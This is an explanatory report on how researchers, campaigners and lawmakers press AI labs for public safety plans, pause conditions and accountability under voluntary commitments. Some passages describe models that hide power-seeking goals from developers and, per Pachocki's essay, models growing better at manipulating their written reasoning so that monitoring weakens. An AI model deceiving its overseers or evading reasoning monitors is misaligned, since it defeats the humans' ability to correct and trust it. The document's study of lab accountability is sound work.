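# Demanding public answers from AI labs: how requests for stated strategy and accountability work in practice

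## What it means to ask an AI company for a public answer

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which are used in products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. People call them AI labs, or sometimes "frontier labs" because they build the most advanced systems (Fortune, 2026). Since 2022, researchers, campaigners, legislators and some of the companies' own employees have publicly asked them what their safety plan is, whether they are keeping their promises, and when they would stop. These requests may be letters, posts, protests, questionnaires or official inquiries.

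AI companies' own warnings about their technology are part of the reason people ask what they intend to do about its risks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors in a leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### What outsiders cannot see

Most of what bears on safety happens before a model is released, when the lab trains it, tests it, and decides whether the results are good enough. The 2025 paper *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* lists things a company could tell the public or trusted partners before a large training run begins, including the run's start and end dates, the computing power it is expected to use, how much biological sequence data the training set contains, how capable the company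 expects the model to be, and whether the model will come near a danger threshold. Users can work out almost none of this from the model itself.

With a new model, a lab usually publishes a model card, also called a system card, which reports the model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. A lab may also grant pre-deployment access, which lets outside testers try a model before its public release, or open its records to an outside reviewer, an independent organisation that checks its safety claims. Anthropic, for instance, says the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the evaluation group METR are among those that have tested its models. But outside testers and reviewers mostly need the lab's invitation. In the United States, even government review of frontier models before release depends on labs cooperating voluntarily, as Fortune reported in June 2026.

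Some recent laws require labs to publish safety documents. Where those laws don't apply, outsiders can often hold a company only to its published statements. A statement is useful for this only if it is a checkable answer, one that outsiders can later find to be true or false from evidence available to them. "We take safety extremely seriously" is too vague to check. "We will publish a model card on the day of every release" is checkable because anyone can compare the two dates. "We test every model for dangerous capabilities before release" is specific enough to be false, but it is harder for outsiders to check because the company holds the evidence.

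### Who asks, and with what leverage

Leverage is what the asker can do if the lab does not answer. Regulators have the most leverage when a company needs something from them. For example, an official who must approve a change in a company's legal structure can withhold approval or attach conditions. Legislators can hold hearings, write laws, and in some cases compel testimony, though a letter from a few of them carries none of those powers by itself.

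Investors can withhold their money or vote their shares, and a company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks with some care, because misleading buyers has legal consequences. Employees know what to ask, and labs need them. They can resign, and they can speak to the press unless they have signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids current or former employees to criticise the company.

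Researchers can put pressure on a company by publishing a bad score. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists each company's progress alongside what the institute wants it to do next, so the grade also serves as a request. Campaign groups have little leverage of their own and mostly rely on journalists and politicians for it. In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI compared two promises Google had signed with a dated account of a model release and argued that Google had broken them. Google says it kept them. Sixty British lawmakers signed PauseAI's open letter.

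### What they ask for

Requests differ in what would count as an answer. Some are for a plan to keep the company's future, more capable models safe. Because such a plan is about the future, outsiders can at first check only whether it is specific enough to be proved wrong.

Others ask the company to explain whether it kept a promise. This is easier for the asker because the promise is already in writing, and the dispute is about the facts and what the words meant.

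A third kind of request is for a conditional commitment, a statement that the company will do something, such as pause, if stated conditions are met. The strength of the commitment depends on the conditions and on who judges whether they have been met. If the company's own staff decide whether a model has become too dangerous, the company can make the promise sincerely and keep it fully without ever pausing.

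### The White House commitments of 2023

Requests for an account must be based on a promise, and most cite one of two sets of voluntary commitments. These are public promises to a government or the public, with no legal penalty for breaking them.

The Biden administration announced the earlier set in July 2023. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies undertake to:

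1. red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find out what harm they can do, with testers from inside and outside the company;
2. share information about dangerous capabilities, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with governments and one another;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from outside thieves and from insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
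5. help users tell when AI has made a sound or an image;
6. report publicly on each significant new model, including its limits and its safety tests;
7. give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

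The companies that signed in July 2023 and those that signed in September agreed to slightly different texts. For the first seven, in July, promises about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version, instead compares a new model with the company's own best. The difference matters to anyone alleging a breach. A September signatory that outdoes its own best model owes a report on the new one, even if rivals are far ahead. A July signatory's obligation depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, the promises cover nearly every major model released since, but if it means the day of release, they don't cover a model that only matches a rival's.

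Nor did anyone arrange for checking. At the time PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) carried an Associated Press report that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that the administration had created no mechanism for monitoring them, and also that only the sixth promise, on public reporting, bound the companies to publish what they did. (On the public record, the sixteen averaged 53%.)

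The commitments still stand, in a sense. The companies said they intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and nobody wrote down how to tell when that had happened. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues point out that this did not undo the companies' promises.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

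The British and South Korean governments announced the other set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. One Fortune article (Fortune, 2025) also gives May, but another, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), puts the summit in February 2024. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) online on 21 May, which confirms the May date.

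Sixteen organisations signed at first, and others had joined by February 2025. The list includes many organisations outside the White House group, among them xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the full text, repeats all eight White House promises in a single sentence as "current best practices".

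The new element was the safety framework, a lab's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Each signatory promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In it, the company was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. The strongest sentence in the document commits signatories, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the thresholds.

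How useful that is depends on the thresholds, which each company sets for itself. The company should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, but it assesses the remaining risk itself. The drafters added that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they did not say who should be able to do this.

Later complaints rely heavily on two paragraphs about openness. Paragraph VII commits signatories to public transparency about all this, except where publication would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Paragraph VIII requires them to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks of their models. The words "if at all" allow a company to comply by announcing that no outsider takes part, but it still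 has to say so.

Signatories to the Seoul commitments may also change their approach, provided they publish the change and their reasons. No country enforces the commitments. Still, they have produced a public record. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers, although METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not yet published one. Anthropic was still reporting on its conduct under the commitments in July 2026.

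Governments still use the same method. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". According to Basu, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

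### How a company can reply

Suppose someone asks a lab whether any government body tested a model before its release. A direct answer is "no", or "yes, the UK AI Security Institute did, in the two weeks before release". "Outside experts tested it" is a partial answer, since it leaves out whether any of them worked for a government. If the lab replies that it runs hundreds of safety tests on every model, it has given a substitute answer, one to an easier question. The lab may instead refuse ("we do not discuss our dealings with governments"), stay silent, or act against the asker, for instance by taking legal action, dismissing an employee or cutting off a researcher's access.

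A refusal is in one respect better than a substitute answer, because everyone can see that the question is still open. A busy reader may mistake a substitute for an answer to the question.

Companies sometimes have decent reasons to hold back. For example, details of how a lab guards its model weights would help someone trying to steal them. Wang and colleagues add that a company may lack the authority to unilaterally disclose information it has shared with a government or another company. In either case, the company can still say which part of the question it will not answer, and why.

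### What can change afterwards

A company can reply to a request without changing. Change can happen at four levels, which are easy to confuse: statements, disclosures, written rules and practices. On outside testing, for example, a company makes a statement when it says that it favours such testing. It makes a disclosure when it publishes the names of the testers of its last model and what they found. It adopts a written rule when it amends its safety framework to require an outside test before any model is released. It changes its practice when it gives testers access to the next model and waits for their results before release.

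Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves, so a zero in their scores means they found no sufficient public evidence. The company may have done the work without disclosing it.

Companies can change the rules they write for themselves. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 onwards, five of them from February 2026 or later. A new version may be stricter or looser than the last, so readers have to compare the two. Rules can also be too weak to constrain a company. The Future of Life Institute judged in summer 2026 that the labs' frameworks had "weak teeth", and that they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clarity about who decides.

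### Whether the request caused the change

When a lab publishes what a campaign group asked for, people outside the lab may not be able to tell whether the request caused it. Suppose a group writes to a lab in March and asks it to publish, with every model, the results of its tests for whether the model can help with biological weapons. The lab does so in June, and the group announces a victory. However, the lab's safety team had already scheduled the publication in January, two rivals began publishing such results in April, and a law requiring them takes effect at the end of the year. The group may be right, but any one of these could have led the lab to publish in June without the letter, and outsiders cannot see the January schedule.

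Timing alone is weak evidence that a request caused a company to change. The evidence is stronger if the company adopted an unusual detail that only the request contained, or if similar labs that received no letter made no change. The company's own explanation is also some evidence, though the company has reasons to present a concession as its own idea. Another explanation doesn't always rule out the request's influence. If the letter helped to get the law passed, it also contributed to what the law brought about.

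The Seoul commitments show how hard it can be to tell what prompted a company to publish a document. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy eight months before the summit, so the promise made there cannot have prompted it. The UK government allowed for such cases at the time, saying companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". SB 53, a Californian law, probably prompted a later document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 and says is meant to comply with that law and other regulatory requirements.

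It is even harder to tell whether the White House commitments changed what companies did, because nobody recorded what the companies were doing beforehand. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies signing any future commitments should report after six months on what they did about each one, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the commitments made a difference.

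## Requests to publish an alignment plan, 2022 to 2025

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. This gets harder as systems become more capable, because people struggle to judge the work of a system that knows more than they do. The labs are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Many of their researchers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, which would far surpass people. An alignment plan is a lab's account of how it will keep such systems doing what people want.

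In August 2022, OpenAI published an alignment plan, *Our approach to alignment research*, by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. The plan has three steps. First, people rate a model's answers and OpenAI trains the model on the ratings. Second, OpenAI trains models to help with the rating, since few people can find every flaw in a large program or a scientific paper. In one test, people found 50% more flaws in summaries when a model supplied criticisms. Third, OpenAI builds an AI system that does alignment research faster and better than people can, while human researchers mostly review its work. Leike, Schulman and Wu did not expect human ratings alone to be enough for AGI. One weakness they listed in the plan is that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use.

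### The challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit whose leaders think that superintelligent AI, built with present methods, would probably kill everyone. They disliked OpenAI's plan but praised OpenAI for publishing it. At the start of December 2022 Rob Bensinger, in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, wrote up the view of two MIRI colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that Anthropic and DeepMind should each settle on a plan, "possibly a branching one", and announce it as the organisation's own. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan, even a secret one.

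MIRI wanted companies to write plans even though it did not expect events to follow them. Its main reason was that writing a plan forces a company to put its crucial assumptions in one place. People can then notice where the assumptions conflict and, when one turns out to be wrong, see which later decisions depended on it. Bensinger added that it would be healthy for the labs to compete to have the most sensible plan.

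MIRI accepted that a lab might leave out or be vague about steps that would reveal how to build more capable AI, or strange-sounding ideas that a public document could not properly explain. But it wanted something much more concrete than a promise to build AGI and then be very careful with it.

MIRI acknowledged in a footnote that it had not shown a draft to any of the companies, so its information might be wrong or out of date. Soares guessed that individuals at both labs had plans, or pieces of plans, on which their organisations had not agreed. When the post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, one reader objected that MIRI's staff, unlike most readers, could easily have asked the labs first, since they were well regarded and paid for this work. Bensinger replied that a custom of consulting companies in advance discourages people from criticising them, and offered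 to edit the post if staff at either lab answered. Because MIRI did not ask first, nobody outside the labs knows what Anthropic and DeepMind had already written by December 2022, or how much of what they published later was new.

MIRI had almost no leverage beyond its standing among AI safety researchers. It also had no alignment plan of its own, as Bensinger said when a reader asked. He argued that the duty to have one falls on organisations trying to build AGI, which MIRI was not doing.

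### What appeared in early 2023

Three documents came out within two weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, released "Planning for AGI and beyond" on 24 February, as Last Week in AI reported. DeepMind researchers posted slides on their strategy on 7 March, and Anthropic published a long statement the next day.

The slides are the closest in content to what MIRI had asked for. In *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*, Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah (2023) say they expect things to go wrong when a model in training acquires a goal its developers did not intend, starts to seek power, and hides this from them. Their approach is to find the points in training where that could happen, for instance where the training rewarded deception, and to steer the model elsewhere. They say they rely less than OpenAI's plan does on AI to do the alignment research, and more on tools for detecting dangerous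 models. They also say that the slides are "not officially endorsed by DeepMind" and are not a complete plan. MIRI therefore got a team's plan rather than the organisation's plan it had asked for, much as Soares had guessed. Krakovna and Shah later called their title "poorly chosen", because some readers had assumed the slides covered all of the team's thinking on the subject.

Anthropic stated its position as a company in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which describes three scenarios. If alignment is easy, existing techniques are nearly sufficient and Anthropic can turn to other harms. If it is hard but possible, Anthropic's job is to find safe training methods and spread them. If it is practically impossible, the job is to prove this to the world and help stop the development of dangerous AI. The document is mostly a research strategy, but it contains one promise that outsiders could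 check. Anthropic said that "in the near future" it would commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy six months later.

Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes OpenAI's general strategy, which is to release steadily stronger systems so that society can adapt to each. One of its assumptions, which Altman attributes to many at OpenAI, is that the safest course is for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. One reason is that an early start would leave less spare computing power for a sudden jump.

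There is no public evidence that MIRI's challenge prompted any of the three statements. OpenAI was not one of the companies challenged, and Anthropic said it published because more people had become aware of AI progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, within days of the challenge, so the timing fits the public's new interest in AI as well as it fits the challenge. Krakovna and Shah discuss several of MIRI's arguments about AI risk and say where they disagree, which suggests that they had people like MIRI in mind as readers, but they don't mention the challenge. Readers made the connection themselves, and one posted a list of the three companies' statements underneath the challenge. OpenAI's Leike posted the only direct reply there from any of the companies, welcoming the criticism and pointing to a longer defence of the approach.

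### What Soares's comments changed in Altman's draft

Altman sent Soares a draft of "Planning for AGI and beyond". Soares later published his comments beside the draft and the final text, leaving out some passages of the draft at Altman's request. Readers can compare them to see what his private criticism achieved.

| Altman's draft | Soares's comment | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on safety and on capabilities often has to come together | Capabilities run far ahead, and at the current ratio "we die" | Adds that "the ratio of safety progress to capability progress" should increase |
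| Releasing weaker systems first will "avoid" having only one chance to get AGI right | It does not help with the one-chance problems he expects | "Avoid" becomes "minimize" |
| If releases come to do more harm than good, "we would significantly change our plans" | Too vague; please spell it out | Adds "around continuous deployment" |
| A sentence referring to the alignment plan of August 2022 | The approach basically fails unless the early systems are already very aligned | Sentence deleted |
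| A gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one | Releasing systems step by step will not smooth out the changes he expects | Unchanged |

The sentence about the ratio is the best evidence of Soares's influence, because it uses his framing of the problem. Altman may have had other reasons for the remaining edits, some of which gave readers less information. The draft's "change our plans" could have meant stopping development, whereas the published version covers only how OpenAI releases its models. Deleting the reference to the 2022 plan removed a link between the company's general strategy and its alignment research without answering the objection.

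Soares concluded that Altman had reworded sentences to make them acceptable to people with other views, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his mind on the important disagreements. Soares partly blamed himself for being too mild, and added blunter versions of many comments. Outsiders could not tell from any of the published edits when OpenAI would act differently.

### Four questions to ask of a plan

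MIRI's challenge had a second half. It asked readers to write their own critiques of OpenAI's 2022 plan before MIRI published one. A reader who spent about two hours on this produced a list of objections from which one can draw four questions:

1. Who in the company endorses the plan?
2. Which assumptions does it rest on?
3. What observation would show that an assumption is false?
4. What will the company do then?

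The last two questions test whether a plan is specific enough to be proved wrong.

The reader doubted that OpenAI's leaders had endorsed the 2022 plan as company strategy, so treated it as the hope of an alignment team that could not control how fast its colleagues built stronger models. The plan relied on trial and error, which works only if failures come with warnings that people survive. It also assumed either that OpenAI could delay work on its next model until the alignment work on the current one was done, or that the current model, already released, would not be deadly in the meantime. The reader could not tell which assumption it made, and asked what procedure would let the company delay.

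*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* asks OpenAI to state outright whether it intends to reserve AI systems that speed up alignment research for that purpose. Such systems can probably speed up all AI research, and commercial incentives would push OpenAI to use them for everything. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do the right thing once climate change becomes a crisis, but may keep pumping oil while it waits for a final proof that never comes.

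### The plans of 2025

In 2025 OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*. It is an unsigned page on the company's website, so it is clearer evidence that the company endorses its contents than the 2022 post was, although OpenAI calls it only "a current snapshot" of its principles. Its central assumption is that progress is continuous. On this view AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and a company makes the next system safe by learning from the present one. OpenAI also assumes that more intelligent AI can help align superintelligence, but says this is "not yet proven".

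Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, praised the page for its clarity and detail but challenged three of its assumptions. The page explicitly assumes that progress will bring no sudden phase change. It implicitly assumes that AI will remain a mere tool and that economic life will continue much as normal.

The page does much worse on the last two questions. OpenAI says that new evidence could lead it to update its approach, but doesn't say what evidence. It lists things it might do with a model that is too risky for general release, such as limiting it to trusted users or testing it only in secure settings, but doesn't say what it would do if it found that lessons from one system had stopped carrying over to the next.

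In one respect, the company disclosed less in 2025 than in 2022. In 2022 it warned that a model capable of helping with alignment might already be too dangerous to use. The 2025 page omits that warning, although the approach it describes still relies on AI to help with alignment.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), which expresses its author's views and not necessarily the institute's, emphasizes this gap. It points out that nobody knows how capable an AI must be to solve alignment, or to cause a catastrophe. If an AI capable enough to solve alignment is also capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the strategy is lethal. The author also found that OpenAI now omitted things it had once acknowledged, such as its 2023 statement that its current alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". The author argues that a company that says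 it may be building something able to kill everyone has to show that it won't, and that critics should not have to prove that it will.

The same author calls it doublespeak to expect continuous progress and also a world that will soon differ from ours more than ours does from the 1500s. This complaint is weaker, since progress can be both steady and very fast. But speed matters for OpenAI's argument, because a company can learn from each system only if it has time before building the next, and the page gives no estimate of how long that takes.

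Google DeepMind's long paper on technical AGI safety, from April 2025, does better on assumptions, which it sets out in a separate section. Shah and Krakovna again co-wrote it, this time with the company's co-founder Shane Legg. The paper assumes that the present way of building AI will continue, that human ability is not a ceiling, that the arrival date is uncertain, that AI might speed up its own development, and that there will be no large jumps in ability without large increases in computing power or other inputs. Outsiders could look for evidence against several of these assumptions, especially the last. The paper proposes training a model to be aligned, then using monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if the training fails. It describes this as a research roadmap with many open problems, and does not bind the company to do anything in particular if an assumption fails.

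The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), published that November, found no explicit strategy explaining how Google DeepMind would ensure that AGI stays aligned or under control. That is a strict reading, given the paper. Four months earlier the Future of Life Institute had looked for something narrower, an alignment or control strategy in which the company estimated its own chance of success, and had found none at Google DeepMind. (The institute's grades for planning belong with the other scorecards, in a later section.)

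One critic of the labs rejects the idea of having AI solve alignment, and complains that the labs do not admit in their published roadmaps how risky it is. The critic argues that a company proposing this concedes that the problem may be too hard for its own researchers, then relies entirely on a method nobody has used before. The critic compares this to planning a moon landing with wooden rockets and taking comfort in the move from maple to oak. If a company sincerely believes that its bad plan is the best available because its rivals would do worse, the critic says, it should open its roadmap by admitting that the plan is frighteningly risky and that it would prefer a coordinated slowdown. Leaving this out makes a slowdown harder to arrange, because it gives governments and the public the impression that the labs have the problem under control.

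The labs have been franker than this suggests, but mostly outside their plans. When a reader of "Core views" asked in a comment thread how likely Anthropic considered each of its three scenarios, an Anthropic employee declined to give an official figure but said that staff views averaged out to a roughly even spread. The employee called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying". This reply was far more informative about the likelihood of the scenarios than anything in "Core views" itself.

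### Why the companies prefer to iterate

Anthropic defends loose plans by saying that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless". It argues that researchers cannot work out safety methods far in advance, because many of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some of the methods work only on large models. It therefore treats its plans as short-term bets. OpenAI appeals to its experience with GPT-2, an early language model that it held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* reports that Altman now considers those fears overblown, and that the episode led to the policy of releasing models step by step.

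This is a good argument against a fixed plan, but MIRI had not asked for one. A branching plan can leave the methods open and still specify which results would lead the company to each branch. Anthropic's three scenarios are nearly such a plan, but they don't specify what evidence would move the company from one to another.

Anthropic has a serious reason for the gap. It warns that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. If so, nobody can safely test the most important assumption, and a plan has to say how the company will behave without that evidence. Anthropic says it will act as though the worst case may be true until there is enough evidence that it isn't. A reader replied that the company's conduct did not fit this, because building larger models quickly is reasonable if alignment is easy but reckless if it is nearly impossible. The reader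 cited an Anthropic paper in which models went from almost no correct answers in three-digit addition to about 80% after a small increase in size. Given that result, the reader would stop scaling until researchers learned to predict such jumps.

### The statements of 2026

OpenAI's leaders put their names to several statements of strategy in 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman reaffirms step-by-step release and says it is not the only safety strategy. One of the principles is adaptability, under which OpenAI reserves the right to change course. *Built for broad benefit*, which TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* attributes to Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, promises that powerful systems will stay aligned and under human control. Both statements come from the top of the company, but they set out aims, and neither names a result that would show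 OpenAI is failing to meet them.

In *An Alien Mind*, published on OpenAI's website on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) says the company's main bet is monitoring the reasoning its models write out before they answer. OpenAI trains the models on their results and tries not to train them on the reasoning, so that they have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki says OpenAI's own evaluations show that its ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages and actions that the company has to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out their reasoning.

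None of the earlier plans reported evidence against its own central assumption. Pachocki is less specific about what OpenAI will do in response. He says it will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but gives no level of monitoring below which it would do so (the next section covers requests for that kind of commitment). The company is still building an automated AI researcher to work on alignment, the idea that Leike, Schulman and Wu proposed in 2022. It has also begun to write guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Research and releases* describes them as covering frontier training, including the investigation of misaligned behaviour. A published safety case could answer all four questions if it stated what evidence would defeat the argument.

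At Anthropic, the plainest answer to MIRI's question came from Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work. In September 2026, nearly four years after the challenge, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Hubinger wrote the post in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

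## Requests to say when a company would pause, 2023 to 2026

In the spring of 2023, outsiders began asking AI labs to say what would make them stop building superintelligence, which a lab can do even if it has no plan for aligning it. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on the most advanced AI work in an open letter, and a week later Yudkowsky called for an indefinite one in *Time*. In April, *Request to AGI organizations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to have responded to either. It asked each lab to decide what it thought of a pause, write down its view and announce it. A lab that opposed a pause could meet the request by explaining why.

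The post gave three reasons, which it called discourse, coordination and transparency. Labs were well placed to contribute to the debate, so their arguments would make true conclusions more likely. Public statements could also make a deal easier. If one lab said it would support a pause under certain conditions, and another said it would pause if a named rival agreed to certain terms, each would know they had something to negotiate. Finally, the statements could help outsiders predict what a lab would do and judge how far to trust it. By then, seven DeepMind researchers had signed the institute's letter, but probably none at OpenAI or Anthropic had.

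The request allowed a lab to withhold its views if it said publicly that it was doing so. A lab in delicate talks might do harm by publishing its views, so it could say that it was avoiding statements on the subject for now, name the work it was doing instead, and promise an update within a given number of weeks. Outsiders can't tell a lab that is quietly negotiating from one that has never discussed the question, but a promised date at least gives them something to check.

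One reader thought the request would backfire because a company pressed for its view of a pause would write whatever reassured its investors, and would then feel bound by that answer even if it made no sense. The reader preferred to ask at what point the work would be too dangerous to continue, even if rivals kept going. This narrower question is much harder for a lab, because a company can sincerely support a pause that everyone joins without ever intending to stop alone.

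### A model statement, and whether candour costs customers

In October 2023 another post, *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, offered a draft statement for the labs to sign. In it, the company says that it is trying to build AGI, that this is very dangerous and could cause human extinction, and that it is doing so only because of its situation, for example because a less careful lab might otherwise build AGI first. The company says it wishes it did not have to do this, but believes that its participation makes extinction less likely. It also says that it would stop in a different situation, and the draft leaves a blank for "specific, verifiable observations about the world" that would lead it to "strongly consider" stopping.

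The last two sentences make the statement conditional. Without them, a company could use it as an excuse in any circumstances. For instance, a company that says it is racing because of China would have to say what agreement with China or what news about Chinese labs would remove that reason. But "strongly consider" is weak, since a company can consider stopping and still carry on. One reader pointed out that OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond" already explained why the company was building AGI, though it did not say what would make OpenAI stop.

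Another reader objected that candour would put a lab at a disadvantage. If OpenAI announced a 10% chance that its AGI would kill more than a billion people, while Meta went on calling such talk fearmongering, business customers would not want to be seen using OpenAI's products, and regulators might go after OpenAI and leave Meta alone. The labs could avoid this by publishing on the same day, although a commenter worried that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent it. The reply to the objection was that Amodei had already put the chance of his technology ending civilisation at around 25%, apparently without losing much business.

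But that was a chief executive talking, and the objection was about statements by a company. Anthropic's share offering is a better test, because its prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose existential risks. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the offering of 19 November 2026 raised more than $81 billion, the largest sum ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors are not customers, however, and some may take a warning of great danger as a sign of a powerful product. Anthropic's rivals were also no longer silent by then. Still, the objection looks much weaker than it did in 2023, because Anthropic grew to this size while publishing warnings and, until February 2026, while promising in writing to pause under stated conditions.

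### Anthropic's first policy and Karnofsky's answer

That written promise was the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published a month before the October post. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they were and required stronger protections at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the protections for it were ready. The promise did not depend on rivals pausing too, so it partly answered the narrower question.

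Readers disagreed about how clearly Anthropic's policy answered. One complained that it did not say when Anthropic would pause, for how long, or which safeguards would allow it to restart. Another called this "patently false" and quoted the policy's definition of the third safety level, which depended on the results of tests that Anthropic ran. A third looked at the same passages and found one specific condition, several that deferred to experts, and nothing about how a pause would end. The third reader seems to have been right, since the policy said more about when Anthropic would stop than about when it would start again.

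This exchange took place underneath *We're Not Ready*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and was helping to get such policies adopted. People had asked him to say publicly whether he favoured a pause. He began the essay by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He then said that if it were up to him, the world would pause now. Governments everywhere would enforce the pause, which would cover new chips and better algorithms as well as larger models. It might last for decades, and AI development would advance in small steps, each taken only when people could show that it carried negligible risk of catastrophe.

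Karnofsky doubted that campaigners would get this. He feared a partial pause, such as a ban on large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving. When such a ban ended, progress could be much faster than if nobody had paused. For example, he would probably welcome an American law that capped training runs at the current size and had broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first. But he would oppose a pause by executive order that the next president was likely to cancel.

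He therefore backed scaling policies as a compromise. People who think the danger is remote can still agree that a company should pause if it arrives, and he hoped this agreement would make strict regulation easier to pass. He said regulation was necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than the companies' own rules.

Karnofsky's reply came closest of any in 2023 to what the April request had asked for, because it set out his position, its conditions and his interests. But he spoke only for himself, and his reply did not bind any lab. One reader wondered how far his conflict of interest explained his preference for a policy that would let Anthropic keep scaling. His argument also depended on the companies keeping their pause provisions until governments acted.

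### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its provision first. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger under which Anthropic would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. Under the new rule, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, the company will "delay" development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

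| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A model reaches a set level of capability and the safeguards for that level are not ready | Anthropic's leaders think the company is ahead and the risk of catastrophe is significant |
| Consequence | Stop training | "Delay" development |
| Position in the race | Irrelevant to the condition | Applies only if Anthropic leads |
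| Other promises | Safeguards for each level | More disclosure of risks, and safety efforts that match or surpass competitors' |

Both parts of the new condition depend on the company's own judgment. If Anthropic's leaders think a rival is level with them, the rule does not require any delay, however dangerous they believe their own model to be. It would apply only when they think Anthropic is ahead, which is when the company has the least to lose by stopping.

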